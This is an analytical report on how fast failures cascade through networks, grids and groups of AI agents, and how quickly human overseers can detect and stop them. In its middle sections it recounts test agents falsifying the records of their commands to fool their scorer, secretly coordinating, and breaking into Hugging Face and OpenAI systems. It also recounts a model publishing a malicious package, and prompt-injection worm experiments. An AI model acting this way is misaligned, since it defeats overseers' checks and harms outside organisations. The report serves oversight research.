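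The flood was small by the standards of computer networks. AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation* quotes an FAA statement that put it at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. A single server infected with Slammer sent at least sixteen times as many packets each second. Yet the FAA's older equipment became unstable, and the problem reached 17 of its 22 en route centres, which manage aircraft between airports. According to the trade site MeriTalk, it also spread to several facilities that handle approaches and departures. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout.

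Whether a rate of connection attempts is low depends on the capacity of the lines that carry them. The Los Angeles Times' *What caused the national ground stop?* (2026) reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed copper lines and switches from the 1980s. A digital telephone channel of that era carries 64,000 bits a second. If each connection attempt were a 100-byte message, 250 attempts a second would need 200,000 bits a second, enough to fill three such channels. These sizes are hypothetical, since the FAA has not published the real ones. The reported rate may also understate the load, because the FAA later switched off a broadcasting function on the routers involved and on about 60 similar ones, and a broadcast sends copies of one message to many machines.

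The cause is still partly in dispute. According to *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the contractor said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the device, replied that it was not a router and had worked as configured. On 2 December, Duffy told a Senate committee that the equipment was sound but that L3Harris had configured it wrongly, which led to "overloading and looping of data". AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris had installed 68 others without incident and had yet to hand over its logs from the outage. These accounts are largely compatible, because a setting that is harmless on most circuits could cause a flood on one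 with a faulty line and an older router at the other end. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* reports that the setting in question, which let the device send messages to many recipients at once, was on by default and unnecessary.

It is also unclear how far this was a cascade. Data that loops through a network can strengthen the flood that started the looping, which would fit the definition. Duffy also said that the work in El Dorado seemed to have triggered problems at a second site, in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. But one or two machines overwhelming many others explains most of what happened. The FAA reported a steady rate, not a growing one, and the network stabilised once L3Harris had blocked traffic from those two sites. Blocking them would not have been enough if the older equipment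 had been keeping the flood going by itself.

#### When the FAA acted

News reports often confuse the start of the failure with the order to stop flights. According to the FAA, the failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*, which reprints ABC's chronology, reports that Duffy dated the instability to 3:36 and that the FAA ordered the stop at 3:54. The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage* (2026) also gives 3:54 for the stop. But CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* reports that the FAA announced it at 3:36, and Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* puts the announcement at about 3:30. For the stop, 3:54 is more plausible because the earlier times match the reported start of the failure.

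But the trouble may have started before 3:30. Fox 32 Chicago's *FAA issues nationwide ground stop, affecting Chicago’s O’Hare and Midway airports* reports that the FAA stopped flights bound for O'Hare at 3:10 Eastern time and for Midway at 3:17, citing an equipment outage. The Korea Times attributes the Chicago stop to communications problems in air traffic control, so it probably had the same cause as the national stop. If so, the FAA took about 44 minutes to go from a local stop to a national one, not the 24 implied by the start time it gave.

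The order reduced the number of aircraft that depended on the unstable network, though it did not affect the flood. Officials could take this step without knowing what was wrong. Bedford told a House committee that the FAA knew only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. CBS News reports that officials had identified the problem in the network by the fourth hour. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, not all of them because of the stop.

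### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

Devices that protect individual parts of a power grid can also cause the grid to fail. Too high a voltage damages equipment, so power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage passes a limit. Many plants also help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. When such a plant disconnects, the voltage around it rises, which may push the next plant past its limit.

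ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that rising voltage led to a cascade of power plant disconnections across Spain on 28 April 2025. The voltage was already rising when a transformer in the province of Granada disconnected at 12:32:57 local time, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, plants in Badajoz disconnected. Plants in several other provinces followed within about two seconds, bringing the total loss to more than 2,500 megawatts. The voltage then climbed faster, more generators disconnected, and the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of Europe and had lost power by 12:33:24.

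The collapse took 27 seconds from the first large disconnection, and most of it happened in the last eight, when the loop gain must have been well above one. The first two disconnections were 19 seconds apart, but the rest followed almost immediately. A constant gain cannot explain that change, so the grid probably lost damping as plants disconnected, much as the E-Mini market lost buyers in 2010.

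Operators had been dealing with unusual oscillations in the grid since 12:03, and some of the steps they took to calm the oscillations raised the voltage. In the final seconds, automatic systems began cutting off customers, the standard response to a shortage of generation, but this did not prevent the collapse. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at about 4:00. A Spanish government report identified the chain of overvoltage disconnections seven weeks after the blackout. In its final report in 2026, ENTSO-E attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control.

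### How the timings compare

AI agents are not known to have caused any of the five failures. Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista. AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop Due to ‘Extraordinary Circumstances’* reports that, on the afternoon of the ground stop, officials looked for a link to SMART, an AI tool for managing traffic that the FAA had just announced. But after the hearings in December, Jalopnik concluded that AI did not appear to be to blame. Google, Amazon and ENTSO-E reported causes involving conventional software and electrical equipment.

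In the table, all times after the onset are measured from the onset. "Cause identified" is the hardest column to fill, because operators often learned which part had failed long before they knew why.

| Incident | Onset | Full extent | First human awareness | Cause identified | Service restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | About 10:45 a.m. Pacific | Policy copied worldwide within seconds | Within 2 minutes | Within 10 minutes | Recovery under way at 40 minutes; up to 2 h 40 min in Iowa |
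| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | 11:48 p.m. Pacific, 19 October | Database unreachable for new connections at once; other services over several hours | By 23 minutes, when Amazon posted a public notice | 50 minutes, for the address record | Address record 2 h 37 min; virtual machines 14 h |
| Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026 | 16:20 UTC | Under 2 hours | Within about an hour, from user reports in 74 countries | 3 hours for the missing servers; the defect by 15 hours, when the first repair took effect | 23 h 50 min |
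| US air traffic network, 13 November 2026 | About 3:30 p.m. Eastern, possibly before 3:10 | 17 of 22 centres; time not published | By 24 minutes at the latest, when the FAA ordered the stop | Source of the flood by the fourth hour of the stop; underlying cause still disputed in December | 4 h 45 min |
| Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | 12:32:57 local time | 27 seconds | Oscillations known half an hour before the onset | Overvoltage chain after 7 weeks; full analysis in 2026 | Portugal about 12 h; Spain about 15½ h |

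## How fast effects could spread among language-model agents

A worm copies itself, a trading program responds to a price, and a failing server's requests move to neighbouring servers. Language-model agents mostly affect one another through text, which the next agent has to read and act on before an effect spreads further. The fullest record of how long this takes comes from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents being tested by the AI developer OpenAI found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages.

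### What can pass from one agent to another

A mistaken output can spread if other agents accept it as fact. During the July episode, the agents' containers (the closed-off environments they ran in) restarted in waves. One agent noticed the gap between two waves, predicted a third and persuaded other agents to bring their plans forward. No wave came at the predicted time.

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text, so a document that an agent was only asked to summarise can also carry instructions to the agent. A web page might contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to forward the page. The July agents posted their assignments openly and did not need to hide them. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

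A plan can spread by imitation, without anyone giving an order. When one agent posted working code for falsifying the record of its own commands, other agents downloaded and ran the code.

Agents can also affect one another without exchanging text, by using up a shared resource. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 4 July its agents took down the internal service that supplied their software packages by sending it too many requests. Such an overload can build up as fast as the retries in a cloud outage, because it can reach other agents without any of them reading or writing anything.

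### A million agents in under a minute

If each agent reliably influences five others within six seconds, roughly the time needed to write and send 500 tokens, the number of newly influenced agents grows fivefold at each step. The eighth step reaches 390,625 agents and the ninth reaches 1,953,125, so the total passes one million within 54 seconds.

Nearly everything here depends on the word "reliably". For agents that communicate through text, the reproduction number is a product of several quantities, and all but the first are shares that can be well below one:

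reproduction number = agents contacted × share that read the message × share of readers that act on it and pass it on × share not already affected

If each agent contacts five others, 60% of them read the message and half of those act on it, the reproduction number starts at 1.5. If only half read it and a third of those act, the number is 0.83, and the effect dies out after reaching about six agents on average. Waiting also slows the spread. If agents check their messages every ten minutes, each step takes an average of five minutes longer.

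| Reproduction number | Time per step | Steps to one million | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 seconds | 9 | 54 seconds |
| 1.5 | 6 seconds | 35 | 3.5 minutes |
| 1.5 | 5 minutes | 35 | about 3 hours |
| 0.83 | any | never gets there | dies out |

The July agents did not act on everything they received. One set up a mailbox for itself and announced it to all the others, but none posted there. Another read about the attack on Hugging Face, judged it malicious and did not take part.

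Differences between models also lower the share of agents that act. Luna's agents did not react to the fake tweet that led DeepSeek's and Gemini's agents to crash the simulated market. There was little such variety in the July attack. About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most agents also have no connection to one another. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents for these tests, all meant to work alone, and 1,200 of them took part in the messaging. That is 6% if there were 20,000 agents, and less if there were more.

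Quotas limit the speed of any cascade that has to go through a model provider. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for much of their analysis and described their eventual OpenAI limit of 400 million tokens a minute as unusually high. If each agent in the illustration reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500, that limit would allow 16,000 agents to act every six seconds. The cascade would reach the limit at about the sixth step and then add only 16,000 agents per step, so it would take nearly seven minutes to pass one million. Slammer's growth similarly levelled off once it had filled the available bandwidth. Agents spread over many accounts and providers would have a higher combined limit.

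Cost is a weaker limit. A million agents processing 2,500 tokens each would use 2.5 billion tokens, which would cost $12,500 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Because many owners would share that cost, it would not stop a cascade in time.

To replace these invented shares with real ones, researchers would have to record how many agents read each message, how many then acted on it, and the time between reading it and sending the next one. They would also need a comparison group of identical agents that never saw the message, because some agents would have done the same thing anyway. This comparison is probably the hardest measurement to get from a real incident, and it would have made a big difference in July.

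### Experiments from 2024

In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and could share images. They placed a manipulated image in one agent's memory. The image led agents to behave harmfully and to pass it on. After about thirty rounds of chat, nearly every agent was affected.

Thirty rounds is close to the minimum. If agents meet in pairs, the number affected can at most double in each round, so reaching a million agents takes at least twenty rounds. The time this takes depends on how often the agents chat. Thirty rounds take three minutes at six seconds per round, and more than a day if each agent chats once an hour. The agents all used the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so they had the same weakness. In Gu and colleagues' equations, the image can also die out if agents lose it quickly enough compared with how often they pass it on.

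In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi wrote an email containing a prompt that caused an AI email assistant to copy the prompt into its own messages. Other assistants could then pick it up from those messages. The prompt's speed would depend mainly on how often the assistants process their mail.

Both experiments showed that self-copying content can spread among agents, but they used models that are now several generations old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The July incident was not designed as an experiment, but it is much more useful for estimating how fast effects spread in real time.

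### How the July agents found one another

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the targets. Agents given an impossible task searched for a way to cheat. Their isolation failed because they all installed software through a shared service that let them leave text for one another and reach the internet.

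The main message board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it, so the number of agents posting had doubled about every 31 minutes, a little slower than the Code Red worm spread. Growth then slowed sharply. After six hours, 76 agents had posted, and at that pace the next doubling would have taken nearly six hours.

The board eventually reached about 1,200 agents, largely because OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about one every six seconds across the whole group. By comparison, every agent in the million-agent illustration influences five others in that time.

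It is hard to tell how much of this was a cascade, because the agents also had a shared cause. Their tasks were impossible, so they searched the shared service for a way to cheat and came across the board while searching. If OpenAI had switched off the agent that started the main board, the others would probably have gathered somewhere else, because a different group had set up another board about five hours earlier.

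The same thing happened with smaller inventions. Two agents invented mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing of the first. At least three agents seem to have falsified the output of their commands before the agent whose method became popular did. Agents that run on the same model and face the same problem tend to arrive at the same ideas, which looks like spread from the outside.

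### How long it took one agent to copy another

On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent published code that added false text to the recorded output of its commands. At 17:04 another agent asked whether this could fool the program that scored the test, and it got a reply by 17:10, judging by the times the agents wrote in their messages. At least 30 agents had falsified some output by the end of the day, and at least 96 had by 13 July.

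Mailboxes spread more slowly. The version that lasted appeared early on 10 July. About eight hours passed before another agent set up a mailbox that Wijk and colleagues could show a third agent had copied, but the third agent found and copied it within about seven minutes.

Some of the copying did harm within minutes. On the evening of 9 July, a group of agents tried an experiment that overloaded the system that ran their commands. Seven agents stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding sixteen hours, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that the experiment stopped them. Another agent then warned the rest to stop.

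### How participation in the attack grew

The agents turned to Hugging Face mostly to find out how ExploitGym scored them. They assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents had taken the idea from a paper about the test, and newcomers learned it from the board as established fact.

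The main events, with reconstructed times in UTC, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posts them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal files |
| 11 July, about 06:00 | Participation starts to climb steeply |
| 11 July, 08:00–09:00 | Peak hour for joining, with 100 new participants |
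| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |

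Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% were already taking part in some way when the file-reading method appeared, and the share then rose above 90%. If the share reached 90% by 16:00, a logistic curve through the two points gives an early doubling time of a little over two hours, five or six times Code Red's.

Agents joined in bursts after each breakthrough, though, not at a smoothly changing rate. This was because one post on the board could reach every agent that looked at it. New recruits did not have to recruit others, so the attack spread more like a broadcast than a worm, and its speed depended mainly on how often someone had something new to post.

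The agents' recorded reasoning is consistent with this. Of the 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, 97 cited access to the scoring program or information about it as a reason, while 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping the others. Most apparently read the news and worked out for themselves that the attack might be useful. An AI model classified the reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its classifications carefully. The same model sometimes made mistakes elsewhere in their analysis, and the timestamps for individual actions are estimates. The times in the table are therefore probably right to within an hour or so, but are not reliable to the minute.

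### When people noticed

According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving notes for one another in the package service since May, and an internal team observed this around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline and replaced it with a clean copy, which erased the old messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by 17:00 on 8 July. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model while the earlier board existed. The agents may therefore have learned in training to look for such a board. If so, deleting the messages would not have been enough to stop them from using one again.

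None of the agents alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found that only between three and six agents had considered it.

Hugging Face was the first to act against the intruders. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion, which had spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this alert did not. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later technical account, which dates the agents' last recovered action to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That was nearly 58 hours after an agent first read files on a Hugging Face server.

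The attack had already lost most of its force a day and a half earlier, when many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but they don't know which one. There is no sign that anyone stopped the agents because of the attack.

OpenAI took another week to find out that it was involved. The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company on 20 July to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, but by then the main board was more than eleven days old.

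### The package that ran on fifteen systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which one of its models reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest happened in April, about three months before the company reported it.

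In one of these incidents, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, while trying to solve a security exercise. Willison (2026), summarising Anthropic's account, writes that automated scanners had the package removed an hour after it was published, but it had already run on "15 real systems". One belonged to a security company that, as SecurityWeek explains, regularly installs Python packages to scan them. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's infrastructure.

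Fifteen systems in an hour is an average of one every four minutes, but it isn't a growth rate, because every installation came from the same upload and nothing in the published account suggests that an affected system infected another. That makes it a case of one agent doing harm in many places at once, unlike the ChainDrop worm. It still shows how quickly an agent's output can start running on strangers' machines when those machines install software automatically. Automated systems were also the reason the incident ended so soon.

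### Network speed, or minutes to days?

The record so far shows effects spreading among agents over minutes to days. Hugging Face's logs of an intrusion show about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average, although the company wrote that AI-driven attacks operate "at machine speed". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. This pace is very fast for a team of human attackers but very slow for a network, where a packet could cross the Atlantic about 550 times in 22 seconds.

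The agents spent most of the time working out what to do next. They took 19 hours to get from the first working credentials to the file-reading method, and about another 11 hours to start running commands on a server. OpenAI reports that they then needed just under 13 hours to turn control of a single process into administrative access to several clusters. Once one agent had found a method, others could copy it within minutes. A cascade among a million agents in under a minute would leave no time for discovery, so it would need a message that works on first reading and agents that are always checking for messages. The agents that discovered the board when the attack was well under way came closest to this, since they joined in very quickly.

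Faster models would shorten these delays, and so would a method prepared in advance. The agents also automated part of the work by installing an ordinary program on Hugging Face's servers to check for new commands every five seconds. An agent still had to write each command, but a command posted once could then reach every server running the program within about five seconds.

At the other extreme, text can go unused until another agent finds it. On 13 July the agents stole a key that let them forge administrator credentials for the package service, and they left it in the service's storage. Six days later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found the key and code for using it, and regained administrator access. Most of the agents on the original board had stopped running a week before.

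## How quickly people can detect and stop a cascade

According to the third premise of the argument from speed, people cannot detect, understand and stop a cascade before it has spread. Their response has six stages. The signal must stand out from ordinary noise, a person or machine must raise an alert, someone must attend to it, that person must work out what is happening, someone with authority must decide what to do, and the command must take effect on the machines. The stages can overlap, and people sometimes skip one, but a long delay in any of them can be enough to let the cascade spread before people stop it.

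### From the first signal to the command

A cascade is hard to detect early because it starts small. If monitors can detect a worm only once it has infected 1,000 machines, it must first double ten times. That takes a minute at Slammer's rate and nearly four hours at Code Red's. A lower threshold allows earlier detection but raises more false alarms. Large signals can also be ambiguous. In November 2026, Microsoft took three hours to tell a shortage of servers from a surge in traffic.

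Software can raise an alert within seconds, but a cascade may set off more alerts than an operator can handle. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems in industrial plants, treats about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable for one operator, and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. If every affected machine raises its own alarm, the operator has more than ten once the number of affected machines has doubled four times, which took the Slammer worm 24 seconds.

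Psychologists have timed attention more precisely than the other stages. The healthy control group in *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* took a median of 250 milliseconds to respond to a light and 209 to a sound. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, point out that results differ markedly between laboratories, partly because the computers that run the tests add delays. Average times in the literature range from 200 to 600 milliseconds, according to *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue*. A packet can cross the Atlantic six times in 250 milliseconds. Someone with that reaction time could press a button about halfway through the simulated flash worm's half-second spread, but only if they already had a finger on the button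 and were waiting for that exact signal.

People who are doing something else take much longer to respond. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping gives drivers at least ten seconds to take over after the car alerts them, before it starts to stop itself. Engineers on call may be asleep or away from their desks. Google's handbook on site reliability engineering gives typical response targets of five minutes for the most urgent services and thirty minutes for less urgent ones. Those targets cover only the time until an engineer starts work on the problem.

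Google's engineers took ten minutes to understand the problem in June 2025, and Amazon's took fifty minutes in October. Nuclear safety rules allow for delays of this size. Under the American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, designers may count on an operator only after allowing minutes for diagnosis and additional time for carrying out the action. German plants are generally designed so that automatic systems can cope without help for the first thirty minutes. If a plant cannot wait that long for an operator, its designers have to automate the response.

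A person who understands the problem may still lack the authority to act, or may decide not to. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' improvised message board but saw no need to stop the run. For senior officials, the decision may also depend on who is to blame. In RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. In the Hugging Face case, attribution came a week after the company had shut the intruders out.

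The command can also be slow to take effect. Amazon's engineers finished restoring an address record 107 minutes after tracing their outage to it. A switch prepared in advance shortens this stage, but Google had one and still needed up to forty minutes from the start of its failure to turn off the faulty code everywhere.

### How far a cascade gets in the meantime

During a delay T, a cascade with a doubling time d grows by a factor of

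growth = 2^(T ÷ d)

as long as it has enough unaffected machines left to reach. The table applies this to several of the cascades described so far. The second row is the invented group of a million agents with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a step time of six seconds. "Over" means that the cascade has run out of machines.

| Cascade | Doubling time | Growth in 10 seconds | In 1 minute | In 5 minutes | In 1 hour |
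|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 5.9 seconds | 3.2-fold | 1,150-fold | Over | Over |
| Invented agents | 10.3 seconds | 2-fold | 58-fold | Over | Over |
| Code Red | 23 minutes | None to speak of | 3% | 16% | 6-fold |
| ChainDrop | 26 minutes | None to speak of | 3% | 14% | 5-fold |
| OpenAI's agents joining their message board, first three hours | 31 minutes | None to speak of | 2% | 12% | 4-fold |
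| First npm worm | 6 hours | None to speak of | None to speak of | 1% | 12% |

An engineer who meets Google's five-minute target would respond before Code Red had grown much, but too late to stop Slammer. Responders' skill matters most for cascades somewhere between these two speeds. A cascade that doubles every two minutes grows about sixfold in five minutes and a thousandfold in twenty, so a well-rehearsed team might contain one that an unprepared team could not. None of the measured cascades in the table falls in that range.

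The growth formula can also be turned round to give the time that people have once they have noticed something:

time left = d × log₂(largest acceptable size ÷ size at detection)

Suppose monitors detect a worm once it has infected 1,000 machines, and people are willing to let it infect a tenth of the vulnerable ones. Code Red would reach that limit at 36,000 machines, after about five more doublings, so people would have two hours to stop it. Slammer would reach the limit at 7,500 machines, in 17 seconds. Earlier detection adds only limited time. If monitors had caught Slammer at ten infected machines, people would have had 56 seconds.

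### Correcting a disturbance bit by bit

Operators often cannot simply switch the system off. They have to keep the voltage in a grid or the load on a service near its target, so they push back against a disturbance, watch the result and adjust. Suppose the disturbance x grows at a rate r, and the operators push back with a strength k. Their correction takes effect only after a delay T, so it is in proportion to the disturbance as it was then:

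dx/dt = r × x(t) − k × x(t − T)

Over a short delay, x(t − T) is roughly x(t) − T × dx/dt. Putting this into the equation gives

(1 − kT) × dx/dt = (r − k) × x

The disturbance shrinks if k is greater than r and kT is less than one. A weaker correction loses to the growth. A stronger one keeps pushing after the disturbance has gone, which starts a swing in the opposite direction, and each swing is larger than the last. Both conditions can hold only if

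rT < 1

The exact solution allows a somewhat stronger correction than this approximation but gives the same limit on rT. Since r is 0.69 ÷ d, the delay must be shorter than 1.44 doubling times. Using the published doubling times of 8.5 seconds for Slammer and 37 minutes for Code Red, the limits are about 12 seconds and 53 minutes. If the published figures are really values of 1 ÷ r, as the worms' infection rates suggest, the limits are 8.5 seconds and 37 minutes.

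Even these limits overstate what operators could do. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds and a ten-second delay, they would have to remove, each second, between 8.2% and 11% of the disturbance they see. Nobody could find a range that narrow by trial and error during an emergency.

A single complete shutdown avoids this problem because it needs no tuning. Once it has reached every machine, growth ends, whatever rT is. When rT equals one, the disturbance has grown only 2.7-fold during the delay, so a shutdown then would be an excellent result. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles every 8.5 seconds has reached about 130 machines after a minute, and a shutdown at that point would still save nearly all the others. Overshooting doesn't matter with worms either, since the number of infected machines cannot fall below zero. The stability limit applies to systems that can swing in both directions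 and that people need to keep running.

### How fast a defence against worms has to be

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated defences against a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine sending ten probes a second. They compared two defences, each of which starts after a delay called the reaction time. Address blacklisting makes every machine ignore traffic from an infected machine, with the delay counted from when that machine was infected. Content filtering makes every machine ignore packets that carry the worm's signature, with the delay counted from the first infection. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines for 24 hours.

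Blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes. An infected machine sent ten probes a second, and one probe in 12,000 hit a vulnerable machine, so it took about 20 minutes to find its next victim. If it was blocked later than that, it infected more than one other machine on average, and the worm kept growing. This is the condition rT < 1 again, but here rT is the reproduction number.

Content filtering could take up to two hours to react to Code Red and still hold infections to 1%, because one signature blocks every copy of the worm. For a worm that sent 100 probes a second, ten times as fast as Code Red, Moore and colleagues report that blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes to hold infections to 10%, and filtering within 18 minutes. Another passage in their paper pairs the 18 minutes with 1%, but 10% fits their other results better, because filtering should have only a tenth of the two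 hours, or 12 minutes, to hold this faster worm to 1%. At 1,000 probes a second, filtering had two minutes.

These times all assume that every network has the defence and that everyone learns of the worm at the same moment. Moore and colleagues then tested more realistic arrangements, using a map of the internet from the day of the Code Red outbreak. With a two-hour reaction time and filters at the edge of three-quarters of the networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers held it below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through those providers.

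When the worm sent 100 probes a second, even the 100 largest providers, however quickly they reacted, could not keep infections below 18%, because about 1% of the paths between vulnerable machines did not pass through any of them. If those paths were spread evenly, the worm would grow at a hundredth of its normal speed, doubling every 2.3 hours instead of every 83 seconds. At that rate, it could still grow more than a thousandfold in a day.

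By these figures, people would have had enough time to respond to Code Red if they had prepared a filter and could have installed it nearly everywhere within two hours. But they had no way to act together. Some administrators blocked the worm by hand on their own networks, which protected parts of the internet but did not stop the spread. Most owners took sixteen days to remove the flaw, and thousands of machines still had it six weeks later. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours and that containment would have to be automatic. *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, drew the same conclusion from Slammer.

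### Why overseers get slower

Automation also makes people worse at the job it leaves to them. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely run the system by hand lose the skill, and they get less practice as the automation becomes more reliable. They also know little about the system's current state when they suddenly have to step in. The emergencies they have to handle tend to be the hardest cases, because those are the ones the designers could not automate.

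In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to people who supervise AI agents. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than its user can review them, and it keeps stopping to ask for permission. After enough requests, users approve them without paying close attention. Experienced developers have been found to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop in which developers train agents on careless approvals, and the agents learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that lead to more careless approvals.

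Requiring a person to approve each action is, in principle, a strong defence against a fast cascade, because it delays every step. If each agent has to wait a minute for approval, no chain of agents can move faster than one step a minute. But reviewing every action is a lot of work. A reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's logs would have needed more than six days without sleep to review four and a half days of activity. If reviewers get tired and start clicking "approve" after one second, they add almost no delay and catch almost nothing.

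Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions for a single review, planting known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, and giving people breaks, rotation and regular practice without the agent. They answer the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that people judge the results a search engine returns but have to authorise an agent's actions while it works. The argument is plausible, but part of the evidence comes from developers' own reports and from studies of chatbots and essay writing. Researchers would have to test people on stopping agents to find out how much slower or less accurate they become at it.

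Some of the proposed remedies would also slow people down. A prompt that makes reviewers explain their reasoning may improve an approval, but it would be a bad thing to require before an emergency stop.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that its staff took about 45 minutes to stop. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

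The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had installed new code on the router's servers in the days before, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The function had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and had not tested the function since.

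Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the old function. These emails were the first warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders nonstop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

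Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up in one account at the opening, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit or raise an alarm when the position passed it, which would have taken about a second at that morning's average rate. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

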